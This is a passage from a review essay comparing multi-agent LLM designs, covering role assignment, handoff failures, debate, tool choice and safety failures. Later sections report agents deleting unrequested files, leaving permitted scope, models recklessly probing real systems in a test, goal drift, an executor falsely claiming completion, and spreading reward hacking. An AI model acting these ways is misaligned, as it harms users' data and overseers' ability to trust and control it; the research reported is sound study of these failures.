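The main example is AgentVerse. It chooses roles for each task, but the recruitment step is fixed, and the model has to list a set number of agents in a particular format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors that left the system without a final answer caused 22% of AgentVerse's failures on the science questions in GPQA, 53% on MMLU-Pro and 57% on the mathematics test MATH.

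The researchers chose this model for closer study because AgentVerse had done unusually badly with it, so these rates aren't typical. With the 72B model from the same family, AgentVerse got 72.0% right on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than the 69.8% the model got alone. A strict format therefore requires a certain level of ability, and a model below that level may do better without the extra structure.

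Strict formats can distort the scoring too. With Llama 3.3 70B, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model extracted its answers and compared them with the correct ones, but only 25.6% under a common text-matching rule. The scoring methods based on language models agreed with human judgement more than 98% of the time, while the best text-matching rule agreed only 65% of the time.

### Information lost between roles

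In the earlier model of handoffs, each handoff has a fixed chance of losing something important. An example from HyperAgent shows how an agent's role can cause that loss. HyperAgent divides software repair between a Planner and several specialists, including a Navigator that finds relevant code for the Planner. While investigating a bug in a plotting library, the Navigator worked out a possible fix, but its message to the Planner contained only the code it had found.

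Cemri and colleagues classify this as both disobeying the role, since the Navigator wasn't supposed to look for solutions, and withholding information. If the Navigator had kept more strictly to its role, it would have avoided the first failure, but the Planner still wouldn't have had the fix. A message format with a field for possible solutions might have helped, if the designer had thought to include one.

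Sometimes the message does contain the information, but the next agent misreads it. In the same run, another specialist explained that its output was only an example. The Planner thanked it for running the test and concluded that the test had passed.

Adding more fields also can't help when nobody knows yet which details are important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in diagnosing computer faults. An agent can't keep every log in its context, so it summarises what it has read. It may leave out a small rise in traffic that seems irrelevant but turns out, an hour later, to explain the whole fault.

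### Plans that cannot be reopened

Because MetaGPT's Architect can't send the requirements back, the later roles can all do good work and still deliver the wrong product. A fixed procedure doesn't have to be this rigid. Jha and colleagues built a system called EoG in which ordinary software controls the investigation of a fault:

1. The software picks a service to examine and collects its logs and other data.
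2. A language model labels the service as healthy, as the origin of the fault, or as a symptom of a fault elsewhere. It can also defer if the evidence is unclear.
3. If a label changes, the software tells the connected services and has the model examine them again.
4. The investigation ends when no labels are changing or the budget runs out.

In one example, a database runs out of memory during a flash sale and at first appears to be the source of the fault. Traffic data then shows that it was overloaded with requests, so the model relabels it as a symptom, and the software traces the requests to the sale. Without this correction, the operators would have restarted the database, and it would have run out of memory again.

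An experiment on 35 faults, with three runs for each, tested whether it helps to reopen earlier judgements. A root cause counted as identified if the system found it in at least two of the three runs. With GPT-5.1, the fixed procedure identified 82.9% of root causes, which rose to 88.6% when it could reopen judgements. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the share rose from 40.0% to about 66%. Weaker models probably gained more because they made more mistakes in their initial judgements.

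Letting agents examine anything in any order did not alone solve the problem. The study also tested ReAct agents, which had this freedom, and found that they often kept early wrong beliefs despite later evidence. Changing the order of an investigation, without adding information, improved the consistency of their results by 14 to 70%.

The researchers also asked a ReAct agent to follow EoG's whole procedure, as described in a prompt. With GPT-5.1, the agent identified 40.0% of root causes in at least one of three runs but only 2.9% in at least two. When software enforced the procedure, the figures were 91.4% and 88.6%. A developer who wants agents to revisit earlier decisions should therefore build that step into the software instead of only asking for it in a prompt.

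However, reopening earlier work takes less effort in EoG than it would in MetaGPT. EoG only has to reread some logs, while a change to MetaGPT's requirements may mean redoing the design, the code and the tests. A designer would need to decide which problems justify the extra work and how many times the team may go back.

### One faulty agent in the team

The sabotage experiment that included CAMEL also tested how well different team structures cope with a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues sabotaged one agent in each of six systems, either by rewriting its profile or by inserting errors into its messages. By default, the second method changed a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message.

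| Structure | Systems | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Flat: agents talk back and forth as equals | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical: one agent judges or directs the others | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

In MetaGPT, the faulty agent was the Engineer, and only the test engineer came after it. In MAD, a debate system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge could choose the other debater's answer. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to having several versions of an answer. They didn't test a linear team with two independent engineers, which might recover just as well.

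The mix of tasks also favoured the hierarchical systems. Both did all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, which suffered most from faulty agents. The drop was 22.6% for programming, compared with 9.9% for mathematics, 5.4% for evaluating text and 4.7% for translation. The task mix can't explain why the linear systems did worse than the flat ones, though the researchers also had to rewrite some systems' prompts for tasks those systems weren't designed to do.

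Errors of meaning did more harm than errors of syntax. A missing bracket stops a program from running, so the next agent can easily tell that something is wrong, but it may miss an incorrect discount if the program still runs.

The researchers tried two remedies. They added an instruction to each agent's profile to challenge the messages it receives, and they added an inspector that reviews and corrects messages between agents. At best, the two remedies together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in Self-collaboration and CAMEL, the two more vulnerable systems the researchers chose. The researchers had planted the errors, and planted errors are usually easier to find than natural ones.

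### Can a design predict its failures?

If linear teams are especially vulnerable to early mistakes, a designer might be able to predict how a system will fail before running it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down such predictions for their five ways of coordinating agents, then tested them on the Polymarket questions. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The score has three parts:

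Brier = UNC + REL − RES

UNC depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every design. REL measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. If events a system rates at 70% happen only half the time, REL goes up. RES measures how well the system separates events that happen from events that don't, so a system that answers 50% to everything has a RES of zero.

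| Design | Prediction | REL | RES | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, answers averaged | Moderate REL, high RES | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Debate | Both fall from round to round | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Planner with specialists | Low REL, moderate RES | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Fixed pipeline | Both depend on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Discussion until agreement | Very low REL and RES | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

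Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider three of the five predictions upheld, which is generous. The agents that had to agree had the lowest RES, as predicted, but they also had the highest REL. The researchers had predicted a low REL only relative to the answer the agents settled on, which the table does not measure. The prediction for the planner was wrong about REL. The prediction for debate concerned changes between rounds, but the table gives only the final results.

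The prediction for the fixed pipeline would have fitted almost any result, because a high score could be attributed to a good first stage and a low score to an early error that spread. In the experiment, the first stage worked adequately and the pipeline got the best score, though it used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent agents. To test whether later stages can recover from early errors, the researchers would need to plant errors in the first stage, much as Huang and colleagues did with their faulty agents.

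A larger sample would also help. The researchers estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm that forcing agents to agree is worse than the other designs, and up to about 2,500 for most of the remaining comparisons. For now, designers can use a team's structure to decide where to look for failures, but they can't reliably predict which ones will occur or how often.

### Mistakes that discussion doesn't correct

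Replacing a one-way pipeline with discussion gives agents several chances to correct a mistake, but they often keep it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. The agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates and had problems reaching a consensus in 83.4%, and a debate could have both problems.

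The researchers compared failed debates with 500 successful ones, leaving out programming. The rate of reasoning errors was 35% in both groups, but agents held on to a wrong view of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, because the prompt for labelling failed debates assumed a failure, while the model that labelled the successful ones was not given the outcome.

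The agents' initial answers strongly influenced the result of a debate. The group ended with the right answer about 90% of the time when most agents were right at first, but about a third of the time when most were wrong. Many errors appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

Pitre and colleagues tested whether team design affected failures by comparing set-ups that differed in only one respect and answered the same questions. Giving agents explicit roles, such as Skeptic or Verifier, had no detectable effect on failures. Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures overall, and neither did increasing the team from three agents to seven. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two tests that require combining several facts.

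These roles were only instructions for taking part in a debate. MetaGPT's roles also come with their own documents and actions, and could have a larger effect, since the study doesn't cover software teams that work mainly through files. Still, the debating agents were free to reconsider the question in every round and often didn't. Letting MetaGPT's Architect question the requirements might therefore change little unless something also prompts it to check them against the user's request.

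## Do agents do better when they choose their own roles?

Agents can divide a task well among themselves if each one sees what the others have finished. It is much less clear whether they divide it better than a designer would, because few experiments compare self-chosen roles with predefined ones. Dochkina (2026) makes the boldest claim for self-chosen roles in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, recommending that agents be given a mission, a protocol and a capable model, but no roles.

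### Four ways to share out a task

Dochkina gave teams of agents a range of business tasks and varied how they decided who would do what. The paper reports more than 25,000 runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents, although the three series it describes add up to 20,810. It concentrates on four protocols:

- **Coordinator.** One agent reads the task and assigns roles to the others, which then all work at the same time.
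- **Sequential.** The agents act one after another in an order the designer has set. Each reads everything the earlier agents have produced, then chooses its own role or decides to sit out.
- **Broadcast.** All the agents announce which role they intend to take. They read one another's announcements, then make their final choices and do the work.
- **Shared.** All the agents choose a role and work at the same time. They can look up who did what in earlier tasks, but can't see what anyone is doing in the current one.

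A separate language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

In a pilot, teams of eight GPT-4.1 mini agents worked on tasks from the two hardest of four difficulty levels. The third level includes planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The fourth adds conflicts of interest, such as one between a chief executive and the legal department.

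| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent knows about the others | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | The role it has received from the coordinator | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent | What the others did in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

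Agents chose their own roles in the best protocol and in the two worst, so the freedom to choose can't alone explain the results. Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared and 13% higher than Coordinator.

Dochkina then compared Sequential with Coordinator on third-level tasks, using teams of 16 agents and three models. Sequential scored 0.875 to Coordinator's 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5. Sequential's scores were 12 to 14% higher, or about one and a half points on the 16-point scale.

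### Why finished work might help

For example, a company's new security system might need a technical design, a budget and a training plan. Under Shared, five agents may all decide to be the security architect, leaving nobody to work out the budget. Under Broadcast, they can see that too many want the same job, but they may then all switch to the budget at once. Under Sequential, the fourth agent can read the finished design and see that the budget is still missing.

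Dochkina's explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Sequential and Coordinator differ both in who chooses the roles and in whether agents can build on one another's work. A useful control would have a coordinator assign the roles and then let the agents work in order. If that team did as well as Sequential, the advantage would come from the order rather than from agents choosing their own roles. MetaGPT's agents already work in order and read earlier documents, so Dochkina's explanation partly supports MetaGPT's approach.

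The comparison doesn't control for compute either. Dochkina's efficiency figures imply that DeepSeek used about 47,000 tokens per task under Sequential and about 28,000 under Coordinator. Dochkina acknowledges that the judging models may favour wordy answers, and no humans rated the solutions. Sequential is also slower. If each agent takes a minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes in sequence, but only about two when a coordinator assigns the work and the others do it at the same time.

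### The comparison with fixed roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, the coordinator makes up the roles during the run, after reading the task, much as Aime's planner and factory do. Sequential therefore beat a team whose roles were not predefined, despite what the title suggests. We can learn little from this result about MetaGPT, whose designers wrote the roles in advance.

Dochkina reports one direct comparison with fixed roles, using teams of eight, and the results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%. On the 16-point scale, the gain is about a third of a point and the loss nearly a full point. Dochkina gives no significance test for either difference. Oddly, both models have exactly the same fixed-role score, which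 could be a coincidence or a sign that both comparisons used the same baseline.

Dochkina also cites Sonnet's score of only 0.689 in a separate experiment with fixed roles as further evidence that strong models benefit from freedom. But that experiment and the Sequential one used different team sizes and set-ups, so comparing scores between them is not good evidence of the effect of freedom. The same comparison would suggest that freedom harmed DeepSeek, which scored 0.978 with fixed roles and 0.829 under Sequential.

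Free to choose their own roles, teams of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names across the experiments. Dochkina concludes that agents take on a role for one task rather than permanently. However, counting names exaggerates the variety, because "security reviewer" and "security analyst" would count as two roles even if the agents did the same work.

### Do only strong models benefit?

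Dochkina infers from the opposite results for Sonnet and GLM-5 that models above a capability threshold do better when they choose their own roles, while weaker models need fixed ones. To choose well, a model has to judge its own abilities, reason through several steps and follow the protocol, so it makes sense that weaker models would struggle. Sonnet agents chose to sit out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents only 0.8%, which Dochkina interprets as a difference in self-assessment.

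Two models aren't enough to establish a threshold, since they differ in many ways besides general ability. Some of Dochkina's other results also fit a threshold poorly. GLM-5 gained almost as much as the other two models when it moved from Coordinator to Sequential, and in the pilot even the small GPT-4.1 mini did better when agents chose their roles in order. A proper test would compare free and fixed roles on the same tasks across a range of models, preferably from one family.

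By contrast, *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* reports a self-organisation method that helped weak models considerably, in conditions where earlier methods failed. Agents answer a question independently and estimate how much each of the others has contributed. The system then routes information from the strongest contributors to the rest. These agents organise who reads whose answer and don't choose roles, so the result doesn't refute Dochkina, but it is a reason to doubt that self-organisation in general helps only strong models.

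Nobody appears to have replicated Dochkina's experiment yet. Dochkina plans to release the data, code and prompts once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until someone repeats the comparison on real work, with people judging the results, the experiment is better evidence for having agents work in order than for abandoning predefined roles.

### Teams that don't follow their expert

Choosing roles well means recognising who is best at what, and then acting on it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams without roles were bad at acting on it. In their experiments, four agents with no roles and equal authority first answered alone, then discussed the problem for four rounds in random speaking order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

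Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In one, the team imagines a crash landing on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how much they would help the crew survive. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from NASA's own ranking. The researchers gave one agent the expert information, and in some runs they also told the whole team which agent was the expert. The table shows the average errors, so lower numbers are better:

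| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Choosing a student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert hardly helped on the two survival tasks. The problem arose when one agent knew more than the other three. A team of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself wasn't the cause.

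In the transcripts, the other agents seemed to treat the expert's view as one opinion to average with their own. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert explained that a heating unit shouldn't move up the list because the crew was on the sunlit side and their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another agent called these points valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams whose members compromised more fell further behind the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams that deferred more did better. The same pattern appeared on the sea task, but it could have been due to chance. Larger teams also fell further behind on all three tasks.

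Automated prompt optimisation produced a prompt for the Moon task that told the agents the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. With this prompt, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own error of 13.6. A designer who already knows which agent is the expert could close the gap by having the software use that agent's ranking.

### How far behind were they on ordinary tests?

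Pappu and colleagues found that teams fell up to 41.1% short of their best member on standard AI tests. The "best member" on each question was any agent that had the right answer, so a team could match it only by always knowing which agent to believe.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
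| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests and were well behind it only on MATH-500. The 41.1% is the relative gap between 28.0% and 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects. Still, having four models talk for four rounds is a poor use of computation if the team doesn't beat its best member.

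Discussion beat a simple vote on all five tests, but voting beat discussion in the debates that Choi, Zhu and Li studied. The results may differ because Pappu and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak models. In a simple vote, the weak models can outvote the strong one before it has explained its answer.

When the researchers told the team which agent was best informed on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers chose that agent by checking which answers were right, which nobody could do in practice.

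The habit of compromising may also protect a team from a bad agent. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results were only slightly worse than without a saboteur. They suggest that the team diluted the saboteur's advice much as it had diluted good advice in the earlier tests. This test had only three runs per condition and no expert on the team, but it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a faulty agent did more damage in linear systems like MetaGPT than in teams whose agents talk back and forth.

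Pappu and colleagues conclude that current teams will probably need explicit roles and workflows. They found a weakness in free discussion but didn't test whether assigned roles would fix it. The case for assigning roles is stronger when the designer knows which model is good at what. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that mixed teams gained up to 44% in accuracy when each model had the role it was better at, such as planning or carrying out the plan. Swapping the same two models' roles could reduce accuracy by 36%.

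### Choosing tasks in a shared project

In software projects, agents that choose their own work can also interfere with one another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which teams of up to five identical agents worked on coding projects with 20 subtasks each. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose them. The teams that chose ran into conflicts over shared work and had to put extra effort into communicating.

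Assigning tasks in advance also has a drawback: one slow agent can hold up everyone who depends on it. If agents choose tasks as they go, a faster one can take over the remaining work. Mieczkowski and colleagues borrow this trade-off from distributed computing, where engineers have long had to decide how to share work among machines.

The company Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran into the same trade-off while using agents to build a web browser. Its developers first thought that planning ahead would be too rigid, so they gave all the agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes what happened next:

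1. **Equal agents.** To stop two agents from changing the file at once, each had to lock it first. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. They also chose small, safe changes, so nobody took on the hard parts of the browser.
2. **Fixed roles.** A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of it, workers did the tasks and a judge decided whether to continue. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the team had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't easily change the plan.
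3. **One agent in charge of everything.** The executor took over the planning, and the developers later removed the judge. With so many duties, it stopped starting new agents, did the work itself and announced that it had finished when it hadn't.
4. **Planners and workers.** In the final design, a planner divides up the project but writes no code. It can create further planners for parts of the project. Workers pick up the tasks, each on its own copy of the code, and report back.

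The final system ran for a week and peaked at around 1,000 code changes an hour. Its two kinds of role are fixed, but the agents decide how many planners the project needs and what each is responsible for. Lin doesn't report a controlled comparison, and the developers changed models and instructions along the way, so we can't say how much each redesign contributed. Other designers can still learn from the problems with the shared file, which suggest that agents shouldn't have to manage a lock just to claim a task.

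### Fixed specialisms, free turns

A designer can also fix what each agent does and let the agents decide when to do it. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. The Logger gathers wood, the Miner digs for stone and ore, and the Smith makes things. Before each turn, every agent bids a number for the chance to act, and the highest bidder goes next.

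The agents learn how to bid through replays. The software returns to a turn that two agents bid for, lets the runner-up act instead, and continues to the end. If the replay scores higher than the original, training makes the original winner more likely to bid low in similar situations.

Before this training, the Logger still took about 80% of the turns at step 120, when the team should have had enough wood. After the training, the Logger took about 45%, and the Miner's share rose from 10% to 40%.

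With the same trained skills, teams earned an average reward of 41.5 with trained bidding, 27.2 with untrained bidding and 23.8 when they simply took turns. The difference between untrained bidding and taking turns is well within the margin of error, so bidding made little difference until it was trained. The skills had also developed alongside the bidding, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage. To check this, Xu and colleagues trained another team that took turns from the beginning. It reached about 15 with the same amount of training computation, compared with about 42 for the bidding team.

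### Roles that form around shared artefacts

Agents can also coordinate without talking or having assigned roles, by leaving things for others to find. Biologists call this stigmergy, and ants do it by leaving scent trails for other ants to follow. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated society whose agents wrote documents that set out plans, assigned tasks and divided up space. A model that analysed the society classed some of these documents as institutions because other agents kept consulting and extending them.

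The most detailed recent study is an August 2026 paper by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the paper, hundreds of identical agents build devices in a simulated world and write the programs that control them. Each agent sees only its surroundings and chooses from a fixed list of actions set by the designers. After the agents have gone, a simulator tests whether the devices still work under new disturbances.

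The agents gradually became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, though nobody had assigned these roles. They usually began reusing a technology after coming across a device another agent had built, not after hearing about it. A builder could also run the program it found there, so it could benefit from earlier work without an explanation.

The researchers compared these societies with the best of many separate attempts by agents searching alone. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of devices, but the lone agents were competitive at producing the single best one. The paper describes this as "a bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Separate attempts may therefore work just as well for someone who needs one good design, but a shared world offers more to a project that many agents must extend and maintain.

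The comparison shows that sharing work helped, but it doesn't show whether the self-chosen roles were better than roles assigned by a designer. Self-chosen roles can also become as rigid as assigned ones. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026) summarises a press report on 50 agents that quickly formed hierarchies and created posts such as "sole fertilizer operator". The agents asked permission for trivial actions and never secured a lasting supply of food.

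## What new failures appear when agents choose their own actions?

An agent that chooses its own actions can misread a request just as an agent in a pipeline can, but the mistake may do much more harm. An agent limited to a list of low-risk actions can't do much damage by choosing the wrong one, while an agent that can run any command can do whatever the user's account allows.

When an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, a single mistake can do no more damage than the most harmful action on the list, and n mistakes can do at most n times as much, provided that the damage adds up. A designer can work out this limit for five actions by examining each one. A shell runs any command the agent types, so there is no such list to examine, and the designer has to assume that the agent could destroy everything its account can change.

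### A request to clean up files

Suppose a user asks a model to "clean up the old files" in a project folder. The folder contains temporary files from building a program, abandoned drafts and the only copy of a customer survey, which nobody has opened for two years. The user wants to get rid of the temporary files and the drafts, but the model takes "old" to mean anything untouched for a year, which includes the survey.

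In a system like MetaGPT, a maintenance role might have two actions, one that lists files and one that empties the temporary files folder. The model can write that the survey should be deleted, but it has no action for deleting it. At worst, the role empties the folder and the user has to build the program again. The role can't delete the drafts either, so the user has to do that by hand.

With a shell, the agent can delete everything older than a year in one command, including the survey. If it runs the command from the wrong folder, it may delete other projects too.

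Storing the survey in a folder that the agent's account could not modify would have prevented the deletion. Calling the agent a "careful archivist" and telling it to protect valuable data would not have helped. The model had already classified the survey as worthless, so deleting it was consistent with that instruction as the model interpreted it. The shell runs the command whatever the agent's title is.

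The number of actions an agent can choose from matters less than how much each action can affect. An agent whose only action is "delete any file" could delete the survey as easily as an agent with shell access.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on file systems for agents, lists complaints from Claude Code users that resemble this example. One user reported losing years of teaching resources when the agent reorganised a folder. Another reported that planning mode, which was supposed to be read-only, relied entirely on the prompt and still allowed edits and shell commands. These are individual complaints, so we can't infer from them how often such failures happen.

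### Actions that nobody asked for

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, defines an unintended effect as one that the user didn't ask for, that a careful agent could have avoided while still doing the task, and that breaks a normal expectation about safety or context. For example, deleting temporary files that the task generated may be part of the job, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder is not.

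*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents with access to a shell, files and the network took unrequested actions during harmless tasks. The study covered 500 scenarios, four products and six models in about 7,500 runs, according to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't specify what it was allowed to touch, and in none when the prompt did.

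A limit stated in the prompt can therefore work very well, but users rarely list everything that is off-limits. The study also found far more unrequested actions in products that let the agent proceed freely than in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This is some evidence that giving agents more freedom leads to more unrequested actions, although the products also differ in other ways.

Agents find it harder to keep to a written limit when it blocks their goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) set 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within scope more often than the less capable Sonnet 4.6, by 35.6 percentage points. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily break limits more often, but designers who rely on a written limit have to test it again with each new model.

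In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems while working on a task in a cybersecurity test. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and pursued the task recklessly. One model stopped when it realised the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed parts of the run. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

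The incidents show what happens when a limit exists only in the prompt, but each involved a single agent, so they are not evidence about teams or roles. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but adds that models should behave well even when other protections fail.

### Choosing from a long list of tools

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested how much a long list of tools confuses an agent. They gave four models 102 simulated tasks involving calendars, email and files, and varied which of 100 tools the model could see at each step:

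| Tools shown to the model | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong choices per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Any tool whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Next tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

A shorter list helped only when it contained the right tool. To move a dentist's appointment, an agent has to search for the event before it can update it. The last method shows the agent only the search tool, then only the update tool, so it can't delete the event by mistake. But the software needs information about what every tool requires and produces, and it works out the steps beforehand, which effectively turns the task into a fixed workflow.

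The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's task completion rate rose from 48% to 94% when it was shown one tool at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tools and separated two problems with large collections, which are that a model may see too many tools or may not be shown one it needs. On 150 tasks, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 44% of the time with about eight tools that included everything it needed. It succeeded 36% of the time with all 1,168 tools in view, a difference of only 12 tasks. When a search program chose eight tools for it, success fell to 24%, because the program left out a necessary tool on about half of the tasks. Only one of 1,905 attempts by four models succeeded when a necessary tool was missing.

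Agents rarely made dangerous choices. They had access to a destructive tool in 8,496 runs of the main test and used it in 75, or 0.9%. At that rate, an agent would use such a tool about nine times in 1,000 similar tasks. That may be acceptable if the tool deletes a draft, but not if it deletes a customer database.

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that agents did worse on tasks with more tools available, but those tasks were probably harder, since agents did worse on them even without the tools.

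### Drifting from the task

An agent that chooses its own steps might gradually start pursuing a goal other than the one it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news pushed it to reduce emissions instead. If the agent invests its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal, so a fifth of the money in such stocks gives a score of 0.2.

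Over 30 steps, drift stayed at or near zero for every model except the older GPT-4o mini. The other models then took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully act on it, for example leaving old investments in place.

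The agents in this experiment drifted even though they could do little except trade and look up data, so a short action list doesn't prevent drift. It does limit the consequences, in this case to bad investments. The takeover results also matter for pipelines, where an agent that receives an earlier agent's full record may copy its mistakes. Menon and colleagues didn't test whether passing on a short document like MetaGPT's would be safer.

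Agents can also become less likely to follow written rules as they work. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke rules in their system prompts more often over time when their environment contained appeals to a competing value, such as putting security before convenience. This pressure affected rule-breaking more consistently than the number of steps did.

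Without that kind of pressure, current agents seem to drift very little. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), Bai, Jian and colleagues had agents build browser games from scratch, which took around a thousand model calls per game. Another model reviewed sampled steps from three of the systems and judged that 96 to 100% of them served the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal.

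Kimi K3's lapses, by contrast, were mostly breaches of rules about how to work. For example, it started to code when the instructions asked only for a plan. A designer could prevent that by withholding the code-writing tool until the plan is finished.

### Loops without a stopping rule

An agent that decides when to finish may never do so. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of those searched. But the search missed at least seven other loops and could not detect an agent that keeps working without making progress.

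In one project, if the model gives an empty answer, the software adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tries again. It can retry without limit, and each retry makes the conversation longer and more expensive.

Fixed workflows can have the same fault. Nine of the 68 loops were in workflows, and another 17 came from retry rules, such as asking again whenever the software can't read the model's answer. MetaGPT's Engineer has a counter, but it never ends the loop. All 68 cases lacked an enforced limit, which a designer can add without taking away any of the agent's tools.

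*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining several limits, including a maximum number of steps, typically 20 to 50, and a budget for time, tokens or money. It also recommends stopping when nothing has changed for several steps, such as when the same error keeps recurring. The step limit has to suit the task, since a limit of 20 to 50 would have ended all the game-building runs long before they finished.

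Hou and colleagues examined code and did not count how often agents got stuck when running, so we don't know how much more often agents loop when they choose their own actions than when their roles are fixed.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick this up from one another. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with an agent counted again in each new round.

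Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or dishonestly by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected.

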